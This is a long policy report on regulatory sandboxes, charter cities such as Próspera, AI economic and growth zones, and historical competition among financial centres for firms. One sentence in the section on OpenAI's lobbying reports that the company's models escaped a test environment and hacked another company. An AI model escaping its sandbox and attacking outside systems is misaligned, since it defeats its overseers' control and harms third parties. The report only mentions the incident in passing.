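| Who supervises | National AI authority | Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy | Department of Information Resources | White House science office and the agency concerned |
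| How long | Depends on the project | A year at first, extendable | Up to 36 months, extendable | Two years, renewable to ten |
| What happens at the end | Exit report, then normal assessment | Ordinary rules return unless the state changes them | Ordinary rules return unless the state changes them | Congress receives advice on which rules to repeal |

Because there is no general federal AI statute to waive, the bill would matter most where AI enters an industry that is already regulated, such as medicine, cars or finance, and less to companies that build general-purpose models. Medical and road safety regulators are likely to worry most about the power to overrule them. The White House office has little expertise in whether a particular device is safe, and a company turned down by the expert agency could appeal to an office whose job includes promoting technology. Ten years is also a long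 time for an experiment, because by then a company would have built its business on the waiver and would have a strong reason to lobby to make it permanent.

### What happened with sandboxes in finance

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first financial sandbox in 2016, and dozens of countries copied it. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2024) provides the best measurement of its effects. The FCA admitted young financial technology firms in successive groups, so the researchers could compare the capital each firm raised before and after entry with that raised by similar firms still outside at the time. Firms that entered raised about 15% more capital afterwards, and their chance of raising any rose by about half. They were also more likely to survive and to file patents.

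Firms joined at different times, so early entrants can be compared with later ones, which also satisfied the regulator and are therefore a fairer comparison than rejected firms. But the FCA may have admitted firms just as they became ready to raise money. The study also doesn't show whether Britain attracted firms that would otherwise have started elsewhere. It measures what happened to the firms and their investors, not whether customers got a better or worse deal.

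Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University in Washington, argued in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2019) that sandboxes attract firms by lowering consumer protection, and that regulators who want to look welcoming to innovation may compete to lower it further. A regulator that has chosen a firm and helped it to launch may also find it hard to act against that firm later. Ahern, citing a newer paper by Allen, notes that there is little research on whether sandboxes work.

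Supporters reply that a sandbox test is small and supervised. A firm may have only a few hundred customers, who know they are in a trial, and the regulator can make the firm set money aside for compensation. They say that without the sandbox, the firm might have released the product with less supervision, or not at all. Ahern agrees that small-scale testing reduces the risk to consumers. She also reports that policymakers have seen mixed effects on competition, and that sandboxes take a lot of staff to help a few firms.

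The funding result supports both sides to some extent. Cornelli and colleagues think investors invested more because the sandbox gave them more information about the firms and reduced regulatory costs, as supporters had hoped. But if admission works as an official stamp of quality, customers may also see it as one, even though the regulator never promised that the product was safe. This concern is greater with AI, because many of the people a system affects never signed up to the trial. A cap on customers protects the users of a payments app quite well, but it does much less for people whom a facial recognition system scans in the street.

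### Próspera and the choice of rulebook

Próspera went much further than any sandbox. Honduras passed a law in 2013 that allowed semi-autonomous zones called ZEDEs, with their own taxes, courts and regulations, though national criminal law still applied. An American company, Honduras Próspera Inc., set one up on Roatán with money from investors including a fund backed by Peter Thiel.

In Próspera, a firm in a regulated industry could choose the rules of any of about three dozen countries, most of them rich, or write its own and ask the zone to approve them. A clinic could in principle treat patients under Norwegian medical law while the builder next door followed Texan building rules. Próspera also required liability insurance. Disputes went to an arbitration centre that recruited retired American judges.

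Insurers were supposed to do much of a regulator's work. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents will charge a careless firm more or refuse to cover it, and can raise prices as soon as it sees a new danger, whereas a legislature might take years. This works when insurers have seen enough accidents to estimate the cost and victims can sue, but it works badly for rare and very large harms. If a firm has $10 million of cover and its product could do $1 billion of damage, the insurer would pay for only the first 1%. The most serious dangers from advanced AI are of this kind, and many of the victims might live abroad and have no practical way to sue in Roatán.

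Letting firms choose foreign rules also gave less protection than it seemed to. A firm that chose Norwegian law didn't get Norwegian inspectors, so protection depended on how well a small private zone enforced the rules of many countries. A firm that disliked AI rules could also choose a country that had none.

### How Honduras withdrew its promise

The legal basis for the Honduran zones was shaky from the start. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down an earlier version. Two months later, Congress removed four of the five judges in the court's constitutional chamber, officially because of a different ruling, and the following year it passed the ZEDE law. The zones had little support nationally, and people in Crawfish Rock, the village beside Próspera, feared losing their land. After a new government took office in 2022, Congress voted unanimously to repeal the law. In September 2024 the Supreme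 Court, by then with different members, ruled eight to seven that the ZEDEs were unconstitutional and made the ruling retroactive.

Próspera took Honduras to arbitration in December 2022 under a trade agreement between the United States, Central America and the Dominican Republic. It is seeking about $10.7 billion, which is close to a third of Honduras's annual GDP and many times what the company had raised from investors. The zone's managers argue that the state promised them decades of legal stability. The case is at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), the World Bank's arbitration body, which Honduras left in August 2024.

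Honduras has since partly reversed course. It elected a more business-friendly president in late 2025 and was due to rejoin ICSID on 16 August 2026 after almost two years outside, according to El Heraldo's *Honduras regresa al Ciadi el 16 de agosto tras casi dos años* (2026). In the article, the head of the central bank said that membership helped to give the country clear rules. Rejoining doesn't revive the zones, which were still legally void in September 2026, according to Cruz's *Investing in Honduras as a Foreigner 2026* (2026). Leaving ICSID didn't end Próspera's claim, because the company had filed it before Honduras withdrew.

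Próspera has stayed open. In June 2026, El Mostrador's *Próspera* (2026) described the city as strengthening its hold on its land in defiance of the court while the arbitration moved ahead. A firm there can keep operating for now, but Honduras's highest court has ruled that the city's rules have no legal basis, and the firm can't know whether a bank, a customer or a future government will accept its contracts.

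### Freedom cities

Some of the same people have tried to bring the idea to the United States. In a campaign video in March 2023, Donald Trump proposed a contest to build up to ten "freedom cities" on empty federal land. By early 2025 a lobbying group called the Freedom Cities Coalition, with links to Próspera, was promoting the plan in Washington. In March 2025 Wired reported that its supporters were helping to draft a bill and saw three possible routes: agreements between states, federal enclaves with special tax and regulatory treatment, or an executive order. They discussed letting drug trials, nuclear reactors and construction go ahead without the usual federal approvals.

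No charter city exists yet in a US federal enclave. If one did, an AI developer based there might avoid some state AI laws, because state laws passed after a place becomes an enclave generally don't apply inside it. The developer would still have to follow those laws when serving customers in the states that passed them. Supporters of these cities have mentioned AI, but the examples they develop most are medicine and energy, where there are many more federal approvals to avoid.

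Meanwhile, AI companies have got federal land without anyone building a new city. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for data centres and power plants. These projects offer land, electricity and quicker permits, but they don't exempt anybody from rules about AI.

### HavenCo, the data haven on a sea fort

An earlier company, HavenCo, tried to operate outside every government's control. It opened in 2000 on Sealand, a Second World War anti-aircraft platform off the coast of Suffolk that its owner, Roy Bates, had declared an independent country. HavenCo offered to host data beyond the reach of other countries' laws, with a few exceptions such as child abuse images and spam.

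HavenCo's plan failed within a few years. According to law professor James Grimmelmann's *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012), the company never had more than about a dozen customers, mostly online casinos, and its internet connection was poor. It also still depended on a government, the Bates family, which worried about provoking Britain. Britain had extended its territorial waters past the fort in 1987. When HavenCo wanted to host a film-streaming service that would probably have broken foreign copyright law, the family refused. Co-founder Ryan Lackey left in 2002, the family took over the business, and by 2008 it had gone offline.

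HavenCo closed without a foreign court ordering it to. Most firms didn't want its service because their customers and staff lived in countries whose courts could reach them anyway. When Sealand's ruling family changed its mind about hosting the company, HavenCo also had no independent court there to hold the family to a contract. A place like Sealand would be even less useful to an AI company, because training a large model takes thousands of advanced chips and as much electricity as a town, which are hard to bring to a platform in the North Sea.

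### What AI work has gone to such places?

The AI work in official sandboxes mostly involves specific products. Spain's 12 projects are for uses such as credit scoring, and Utah's best-known agreements are about health. Próspera's best-known businesses have been in cryptocurrency and experimental medicine, including a company that sells a gene therapy for muscle growth. No frontier developer has said that it trains its models in a charter city or sandbox to avoid safety rules.

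The absence of AI firms is unsurprising, because few countries have frontier safety rules for them to escape. A clinic that wants to sell an unapproved therapy, by contrast, gains a great deal from leaving the reach of American drug law. AI developers could have more reason to move if governments began to require licences for training or releasing powerful models, so their absence so far is weak evidence of what they would do under strict laws.

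### Why a zone's promise is hard to believe

A government that wants investment has a reason to promise special rules, but it has less reason to keep the promise once firms have built something they can't move. Economists call this a commitment problem. It affects every zone, and Honduras shows how much it can cost.

Suppose a zone's rules save a firm $10 million a year, and the firm discounts future money at 8% a year. If the rules lasted forever, they would be worth $10 million/0.08, or $125 million. With a yearly risk *h* that the host abolishes them, they are worth about $10 million/(0.08 + *h*). A 10% risk cuts the value to $56 million, and a 25% risk cuts it to $30 million.

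A zone that firms don't trust has to offer them more. With a 10% yearly risk of abolition, the rules would have to save the firm $22.5 million a year to be worth the same $125 million. If the zone makes up the difference by easing safety rules as well as cutting tax, its host's instability will lower its standards even when no rival has cut anything. Such a zone also attracts firms that can earn their money quickly and leave, such as online casinos, crypto firms and firms running small medical trials, rather than data centres that take many years to pay for themselves.

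Paul Romer, the economist who popularised charter cities, anticipated this problem and suggested that a trusted foreign government guarantee the city's charter, so that the host couldn't change it alone. Próspera instead had a company in that role, along with a trade treaty. Investors can win money through a treaty claim, perhaps many years later, but ICSID arbitrators generally can't force a country to bring back a zone. Dubai's promise is more believable because the government would hurt itself by abolishing DIFC, which has operated since 2004 and brings the emirate a lot of business.

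A promise to AI firms can also be too strong, though, because evidence of danger may appear after they arrive. A better agreement would guarantee the terms firms need for planning, such as tax, property rights and the courts, but let the host tighten safety rules after giving notice. Sandboxes do this crudely, because their special terms expire. Próspera's claim is a warning to any small country that promises more. If Honduras had hosted a dangerous AI laboratory under the same terms, its government would have had to weigh the danger against a claim for a third of its national income.

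## Do AI firms move for lighter rules?

No leading AI developer has clearly left a place because of its AI rules, though AI firms often warn that strict rules will drive them away. Electricity matters most in deciding where data centres go, and access to researchers and customers matters most for offices. Legal rules have more influence on where firms register, which costs little to change.

### Where the computing power is

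*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, compiles public information on 500 large clusters of AI chips. The United States had about 75% of their computing power and China about 15%. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's total, and owners who publish little may be missing. The United States has no general federal AI law, but it also has cheap gas, rich investors and close ties to chip suppliers, and the data can't be used to separate the effect of light rules from these other advantages.

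Most AI laws, like the EU's AI Act, apply regardless of where the servers are, so a developer can't avoid them by moving its data centre.

Copyright is different because it depends on where the copying happens. Getty Images sued the London company Stability AI in Britain for training an image generator on its photographs, but dropped that claim in 2025 because it couldn't show that the training had taken place there. A developer worried about copyright therefore has a reason to put its chips in a country with a generous copyright exception, such as Singapore. American chip export licences also depend on where the data centre is.

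### What OpenAI asks of "AI economic zones"

Firms' requests to governments are useful evidence of what they need, because lobbyists rarely spend effort on anything else. In November 2024, OpenAI proposed "AI Economic Zones" in the United States, where state and federal governments would speed up permits for AI infrastructure, including solar arrays, wind farms and the restart of unused nuclear reactors (OpenAI, 2024). In return, a state that subsidised a project could require the company to give the state's public universities a share of the new computing power. OpenAI gave the example of a hub in Kansas for using AI in farming.

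The company repeated the idea in *AI in America* (2025). In a submission to the White House two months later, its head of global affairs suggested exempting some projects in the zones from federal environmental review, perhaps through a national security waiver, and offering investors tax incentives or credit support (Lehane, 2025).

None of these papers specifies how much computing power the universities would get. Goetzel, in a blog post for Harvard's Kennedy School, lists the share as undecided and warns that a region could tie itself to one company before anybody knows which AI firms will succeed. He also cites 2017 estimates that a typical large data centre supports 1,688 local jobs during construction and 157 a year once it is running. A state would therefore give up environmental review, which protects local people, mostly for short-term jobs and computing power.

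The zone proposals include no request for exemption from AI safety rules. OpenAI made that request separately, for the whole country. *AI in America* proposed that companies that voluntarily let federal agencies test their models should be exempt from state rules on the same risks. In a 2025 submission, Lehane counted 781 state AI bills that year and named California's SB 1047 as the kind of law that federal rules should override. That bill, which the governor had already vetoed, would have made developers of the most expensive models test for catastrophic harm.

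OpenAI's position has since changed. In July 2026 Lehane (2026) praised the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He urged other states to copy the laws' main elements (published safety frameworks, incident reports and independent audits) but warned against letting states add too much to them. In August the company asked California to go further than SB 53, a state law it had lobbied against the year before. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements.

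This came a month after OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, so OpenAI had a reputation to repair. An executive at a smaller firm told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could also protect OpenAI from new competitors. Whatever its motive, OpenAI has consistently wanted one set of rules across the country, which no single zone can offer.

### Britain's AI Growth Zones

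Britain's zones come closest to what OpenAI described. The UK government's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) calls slow grid connections the biggest single obstacle to the zones. It promises the zones priority when other projects drop out of the queue for power, permission in some cases to build their own high-voltage lines, and a national team of planning experts to help local councils. From April 2027, data centres in the zones are due to get cheaper electricity, with discounts of up to £24 per megawatt-hour in Scotland, £16 in Cumbria and £14 in the North East. The government says this could save a 500-megawatt data centre £80 million a year.

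The largest discount, £24 per megawatt-hour, would close about an eighth of the gap between British and American industrial power prices. British industrial users paid about 26 pence per kilowatt-hour in 2023, roughly four times the American price, and the discount is worth 2.4 pence per kilowatt-hour. Big data centres may pay less than the industrial average, though.

English councils will keep all the growth in business rates, a local property tax, from a zone for 25 years. The government expects this to bring in £5 million to £10 million a year per site. The money partly compensates local people for noise and water use, but it also gives councils a reason to approve projects whose effects fall on the next district.

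So far, more has been announced in the zones than built. When the government announced the North East zone in September 2025, it said the zone could attract up to £20 billion. The responsible department later described that figure as an estimate of the extra investment needed to use the site's power supply, according to *Zoned by the Applicants* (2026) by EuropeanPowell, a blogger and critic of the zones. Spotlight on Corruption's *Zoned Out* (2026), on which EuropeanPowell advised, found that ten large data centres in the region had received planning permission six months before the zone existed. It also found that 84% of ministers' meetings about data centres were with businesses or their trade associations, and that the government had held no national consultation on the zones.

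OpenAI said in *Introducing Stargate UK* that it would explore renting up to 8,000 AI chips in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 over time, at sites including one in the North East zone. In April 2026 it paused Stargate UK until "the right conditions such as regulation and the cost of energy" were in place, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026).

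OpenAI's pause of Stargate UK is the clearest case of a leading developer naming regulation as a reason not to build somewhere. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* reports that the regulation was mainly copyright, but suggests that wider uncertainties may also have driven the decision. Bloomberg noted that OpenAI was cutting back its spending plans before an expected stock market listing, and a company in that position might prefer to blame the host country.

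Power has also been a problem elsewhere in the country. In October 2026 Microsoft withdrew from a data centre that the British company Nscale was planning in Essex. No reason was given at the time, but Nscale had been told that the site wouldn't have enough power until the 2030s, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026).

Britain added a record 231 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2025, less than half the capacity of the single 500-megawatt centre in the government's example. The zones are meant to draw data centres north, but London's share of operating capacity has risen from 81% in 2016 to 91%, according to figures from the property firm Savills reported in Specification Online's *UK data centre take-up continues to concentrate on London* (2026). There are still few customers outside London, and developers prefer places that already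 have good network connections.

*Healey’s grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (Koopman, 2026) reports research showing that only 13% of Britain's planned data centre capacity was under construction in October 2026, and that more than two-fifths had no announced tenant. The day before, the government had offered priority grid access to strategically important projects that met conditions on jobs, energy and water. Britain was attaching environmental conditions while it struggled to attract builders. But it is too early to call the zones a failure because their main financial incentive hasn't started.

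### Researchers, customers and registered addresses

Most AI companies start and stay where many people already work in AI. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he noted that the state had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. According to Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, 1,073 AI companies in the United States received their first substantial funding in 2024, compared with 116 in Britain and 98 in China. California has passed more AI laws than most American states, so strict rules haven't yet outweighed its supply of engineers and investors. But most of those laws are too recent to have influenced founders who chose a city in 2020.

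Firms also locate where researchers already live. OpenAI opened an office in Zurich in late 2024 after hiring three Google DeepMind researchers there, and Meta hired all three in June 2025. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, said in 2024 that it chose Palo Alto and Tel Aviv because it had roots there and could recruit well. These decisions had little to do with the hosts' AI rules, although visas and income tax can affect where researchers live.

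AI firms place sales staff near their customers, even in places with strict laws. The EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. OpenAI announced an office in Munich in February 2025, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, announced offices in Paris and Munich in November 2025.

Legal rules seem to matter most when firms choose where to register. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware companies with headquarters in San Francisco. In Europe, a company with its main establishment in one EU country deals mainly with that country's data protection regulator. Italy's regulator blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, when OpenAI had no such base and any national authority could act against it. In February 2024 OpenAI made its Irish subsidiary responsible for European users' data, which made the Irish regulator its lead regulator.

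OpenAI made Ireland's regulator its main supervisor by reorganising its subsidiaries. It did not have to move its researchers or servers, and its users stayed where they were. Ireland also offers low corporate tax and a large technology workforce, so the regulator may not have been the main attraction. The regulator is not obviously lenient either, since it fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023.

### Threats to leave over AI rules

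The best-known threat came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in May 2023 that the company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it couldn't. Within two days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. A month later, more than 150 executives of European companies warned in an open letter that the draft could push innovative firms to move abroad. The EU passed the act, and OpenAI has since added offices there.

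In August 2024 OpenAI said that SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state, and it reportedly paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices. The bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, replied that it would cover any developer doing business in California, so a firm could not avoid it by moving its headquarters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, so the dispute was never settled. He objected publicly that it covered only the largest models, however they were used.

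SB 53 became law in September 2025. Before it passed, OpenAI (2025) wrote to the governor that California should avoid pushing start-ups out, for instance through a liability regime. The letter also asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A firm looking only for the loosest rules probably wouldn't have suggested the EU's. OpenAI was still based in San Francisco a year later, when it asked for SB 53 to be made stricter.

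Other threats and moves had different causes. In 2025 OpenAI executives reportedly discussed leaving California because of opposition to the company's plan to restructure as a more conventional business. The attorney general allowed the restructuring that October, and OpenAI committed to staying. In July 2024 Elon Musk announced that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X to Texas, but he blamed a California law on gender identity in schools. The next month he supported SB 1047, although he owned an AI company.

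These cases suggest that threats to leave don't reliably predict whether firms will move, but a threat can work even if the firm never meant to go. A governor who believes it may veto a bill or ask for a weaker one. Competition could therefore weaken rules without any firm moving, so counting relocations would miss part of any race to the bottom.

### What data protection law did to investment and apps

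Few researchers have been able to measure how AI laws affect investment, because the laws are new. The evidence is better for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which took effect in May 2018.

Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared investment in young technology firms in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. The 2018 version of *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* estimates that the EU had 17.6% fewer deals a week than if it had followed the American trend, and that the average deal was 39.6% smaller.

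The comparison can exaggerate Europe's loss if investors moved money from Europe to America. If both start at 100 and 10 moves across, the gap is 20, though Europe has lost only 10. The data also ended a few months after the law took effect, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would enforce it.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), by Rebecca Janßen, Reinhold Kesler, Michael Kummer and Joel Waldfogel, used data on 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the apps disappeared when GDPR, the EU's privacy law, took effect, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of users' choices and developers' decisions to launch apps, the paper estimated that the law would cut the benefit to users by about a third in the long run, not counting the value of better privacy. The measured declines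 rest largely on comparing the periods before and after the law took effect, because most apps were available in Europe and there was no clear unaffected group.

The most relevant study for data centres is *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), by Mert Demirer and colleagues, which used seven years of records from a large cloud company. After the GDPR, European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than similar American firms. The researchers estimate that the law had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data.

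So a strict law can reduce investment, new products and the use of computing. But the GDPR also covers foreign firms that serve people in Europe, so these results are mostly about the cost of selling in a strict market and say little about firms moving away. They may not carry over to AI safety rules for other reasons too:

- The GDPR affects almost every business with customers, whereas frontier safety laws cover a few very rich developers. SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue.
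- Many of the lost apps were small products by developers who could drop them at little cost. A company that has spent billions on a model has much more to lose by giving up a market.
- Privacy rules limit an input that many firms live on, while a duty to test a model or report an accident adds a cost but leaves the data alone.

Rules on training data are closer to the GDPR than testing rules are, so these findings probably apply more to copyright and privacy rules for AI than to testing. A firm can also withhold a product from a strict market, as some AI firms have done in Europe, which is cheaper than moving.

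### The Gulf after the Iranian strikes

The war that began at the end of February 2026 tested the physical safety of host locations, which few zone brochures mention. Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged its infrastructure, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that the attacks took the sites offline and disrupted banking and payments. After further strikes, Amazon expected repairs to take months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

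Cloud companies normally keep copies of customers' data in several buildings in the same region to guard against a fire or power cut at one of them. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that this failed during the war because attacks damaged several sites at once. Customers with copies in another region were better placed. Data embassies face the same risk, since a foreign legal system protects data from the host's courts but not from missiles. Estonia put its backup in Luxembourg partly so that the state could keep working if it were invaded.

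The war doesn't seem to have stopped companies from registering. New business licences in Abu Dhabi rose by 21% in the first quarter of 2026, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi defies war uncertainty as new economic licences increase by 21%* (2026). Only about a third of that quarter fell after the war began, and licences for freelancers, which grew by 261%, probably account for some of the rise. Dubai's figures cover more of the war, and the number of companies at its financial centre grew at a record pace in the first half of the year, according to Jain (2026), in *UAE economy grows 3% in first quarter despite impact of regional war*.

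Registering a company in a city at war costs little and leaving costs less, so these figures don't show whether owners kept their staff there. Investors in data centres had more to consider. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (2026) reported that analysts in March expected businesses to spread their data over more places, with Europe gaining, while the UAE stayed active and looked abroad for sites. Amazon's plan to open a Saudi region in December suggests that the strikes didn't end its interest in the Gulf.

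### Firms that never came

The hardest moves to find are those made before a company exists, because a founder who reads a draft law and starts the company in another country files no complaint and appears on no list of departures. Researchers can look for a fall in new firms compared with similar places, as the GDPR studies did, but AI is growing so fast everywhere that a modest fall would be hard to detect. Safety rules that a host never passed for fear of losing firms are also hard to identify.

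Announcements can overstate how much AI firms build in a zone. OpenAI's British project counted as a success for the North East zone in September 2025, but the company paused it seven months later. The first stage of Abu Dhabi's campus is far smaller than the full planned site. Each site's electricity use would be a better measure, but grid operators rarely publish it.

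## What happened when financial centres competed for banks and funds?

Financial centres have competed for banks and funds since the 1950s, much longer than zones have competed for AI firms. This competition had three outcomes: interest caps and some taxes fell, London and the Cayman Islands became specialists, and Bermuda tightened its insurance rules so that its firms could sell more easily in Europe. The outcome depended largely on whether a firm could serve customers elsewhere under its host's rules.

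### Dollar deposits in London

After the Depression, the United States capped the interest that banks could pay on deposits, under a Federal Reserve rule called Regulation Q. Banks also had to keep part of their deposits in reserves that earned no interest. Neither rule covered dollars deposited in London banks, and by the late 1950s a market in these "Eurodollars" had developed there.

Schenk, in *The Origins of the Eurodollar Market in London*, dates the market's start to mid-1955 and credits Midland Bank. Midland paid 1⅞% on 30-day dollar deposits, when American banks could pay no more than 1%. It sold the dollars for pounds and agreed to buy them back later, which cost it about another 2⅛%. The pounds cost Midland 4% a year in total, when the Bank of England's lending rate was 4.5%. This also got Midland round an agreement among the big British banks not to compete for ordinary deposits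 in pounds.

Britain didn't loosen any rule to win this business. Walter Wriston, who ran Citibank, a heavy user of the London market, recalls in *Dumb Networks and Smart Capital* (2007) that the Bank of England left the dollar market alone even when it controlled the use of sterling. Schenk thinks this regulatory environment was London's main advantage. But *Banking and Eurodollars in Italy in the 1950s* (2022) shows that Italian banks were taking dollar deposits free of reserve requirements in that decade. An exemption that Italy also offered can't fully explain why London kept most of the market. Its dealers, foreign banks and lawyers probably explain much of the rest.

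Some of the cost of this light supervision fell on Americans. Franklin National Bank of New York borrowed heavily through its London branch and lost money trading currencies. The Federal Reserve lent it about $1.7 billion before it failed in 1974.

The United States eventually offered similar terms at home. From December 1981 it let banks open international banking facilities, an idea that New York's large banks had put to the Federal Reserve in 1978. A facility was much like a free zone but needed no separate site, because a bank could run it from its existing office as a separate set of accounts. It could take deposits from foreigners and lend to them with no reserve requirement or interest cap, but it couldn't do business with ordinary American customers. New York also exempted the facilities from its state and city taxes.

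Banks opened several hundred facilities within two years, nearly half of them in New York. Much of the business came from their branches in the Bahamas and the Cayman Islands, many of which had been little more than a second set of books. London remained the largest centre. So competition loosened American rules, but only for foreign customers, and it brought back little of the business that London had built up. Congress had voted in 1980 to phase out most of Regulation Q's caps, but inflation was probably a bigger reason for that than competition from London, because savers were already moving their money out of capped accounts at home.

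Singapore copied the idea much earlier. In 1968 it let Bank of America open an Asian Currency Unit, a separate set of accounts for foreign currency, and stopped taxing the interest paid to foreign depositors. Hong Kong kept its tax on interest and lost the business. Deposits and loans in Singapore's Asian dollar market grew from about $30 million in 1968 to more than $50 billion in 1980. Singapore competed on tax and reserve requirements, but its supervisors were strict about which banks they let in. They twice turned away the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which other centres had admitted and which collapsed in 1991 after a huge fraud.

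### Credit cards in South Dakota and Delaware

Credit cards are the clearest case of competition loosening rules. In 1978 the US Supreme Court decided that a nationally chartered bank could charge customers anywhere in the country the interest rate that its home state allowed. A bank could therefore escape New York's cap on card interest by moving to another state, and still keep its New York customers. The cap was 18% on the first $500 of debt and 12% above that, and by 1980 banks were paying more than 12% to borrow.

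South Dakota abolished its caps on interest rates in 1980, partly because its own banks had almost stopped lending. Citibank then asked to come, the state passed a law inviting it, and the bank moved its credit card business to Sioux Falls in 1981. Delaware followed that year by removing its caps and offering banks a tax rate that fell from 8.7% to 2.7% as their profits rose, if they brought at least $25 million in capital and 100 jobs. Other states, including New York, loosened their caps too.

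South Dakota had 0.3% of the country's population, so it would have borne about 0.3% of any harm from cards sold evenly across the country, far below the 42% threshold in the two-zone example. Other states could do little by keeping their own caps, because their residents could get the cards anyway.

It is harder to say how much harm followed. Supporters of the change point out that caps had made banks reserve cards for their safest customers, and that many poorer households got their first card after the change. But in 1996 the Supreme Court accepted that late fees counted as interest, so a bank could charge whatever fee its home state permitted. The average late fee rose from about $13 in 1995 to about $34 in 2005. Congress restricted these fees nationwide in 2009, and economists later estimated that this was saving cardholders nearly $12 billion a year.

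Citibank stayed in Sioux Falls after other states dropped their interest-rate caps. By then the city had a trained staff and a working operation, and New York's cap no longer mattered. South Dakota's exemption therefore created a lasting industry, even though other states could copy it.

### How the Netherlands Antilles lost its business

Curaçao and its neighbouring Dutch islands built an industry on an American tax treaty. The United States took 30% of the interest that American companies paid to most foreign lenders, so if a company owed a German investor $100 in interest and paid it directly, the investor received $70. If the company set up a subsidiary in Curaçao, the subsidiary could borrow from the German and lend the money to its parent. The treaty exempted the parent's interest payments to the subsidiary, the islands didn't tax the subsidiary's payments to the German, and the investor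 received the full $100.

*Change, Dependency, and Regime Plasticity in Offshore Financial Intermediation* (Boise and Morriss, 2009) calls this the "Antilles sandwich" and reports that nearly every major American company used it by the mid-1980s. FEE, an American free-market foundation, puts the Eurobond market at $48.9 billion in 1982, compared with $33.5 billion for the American corporate bond market, and says more than half of the Eurobond business probably went through Curaçao. The business supplied at least a quarter of the Antilles government's budget.

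The Antilles arrangement cost the US Treasury roughly $100 million a year in tax on interest paid to people who weren't entitled to the treaty's benefits. The Treasury also suspected that Americans were using anonymous Antilles companies to evade tax. But American companies liked the cheap loans, and the government wanted the islands' help against drug smuggling. In January 1984, the Christian Science Monitor's *US tries to stem flow of US tax revenue through Antilles 'haven'* described a dispute between the Treasury and the State Department. That year GAO, the audit office of Congress, listed five possible responses, from leaving the law alone to abolishing the 30% tax.

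Congress abolished the tax on most interest paid to foreign bondholders in July 1984, so companies no longer needed to issue new bonds through Curaçao. In June 1987 the Treasury announced that it would end the tax treaty with the Netherlands Antilles. Tens of billions of dollars of older bonds still relied on the treaty, and their prices fell sharply. Within two weeks the Treasury restored the exemption for those bonds, but this didn't bring new business back to the islands.

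Boise and Morriss blame the scale of the collapse partly on the islands' rigid system of government, which had failed to develop anything to replace the sandwich. Companies still had to file documents in Dutch, and there was no specific law for investment funds or insurance. Income per head in the Antilles hardly changed between 1960 and 1990, while it tripled in the Cayman Islands. The decline of the oil industry also contributed, since the owners of the large refineries on Curaçao and Aruba left in 1985.

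The United States had ended the arbitrage by giving everybody the same tax break. Foreign bondholders paid no more tax than before, and other countries later cut similar taxes to compete for the same investors. This was close to a race to the bottom in one tax, and it destroyed the business of the place that had profited from the difference.

Several early hedge funds, including George Soros's, registered in Curaçao, but the Cayman Islands wrote fund laws in English and became the usual choice. The managers mostly stayed in New York and London. *Global Comparison of Hedge Fund Regulations* (Stoll-Davey, 2008) includes trust among the things that distinguish these jurisdictions, since each gives investors a different degree of confidence. That fits Delaware-style specialization better than a contest to have the fewest rules.

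### Why Bermuda tightened its insurance rules

Bermuda first attracted insurers with light rules and low taxes. From the 1960s, American companies set up "captives" there, which are subsidiaries that insure only their own parent. The island later became a base for large reinsurers, which insure other insurance companies against hurricanes and other disasters. These reinsurers have customers worldwide, including in Europe.

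The EU planned a strict new regime for insurers called Solvency II, which took effect in January 2016. Under it, European regulators would treat a reinsurer from a country with "equivalent" supervision like one of their own, but could require a firm from anywhere else to set aside collateral in Europe. Collateral is expensive because the firm can't use the same money to back other policies. Bermuda's large insurers therefore had a reason to want stricter rules at home.

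Bermuda required insurers to value their assets and debts much as European rules require, publish financial reports and keep real management on the island. It also extended its supervision to whole insurance groups. The European Commission recognised Bermuda's system as equivalent from the day the new European rules took effect. American regulators later gave Bermuda a similar status, which reduced the collateral its reinsurers had to hold in the United States.

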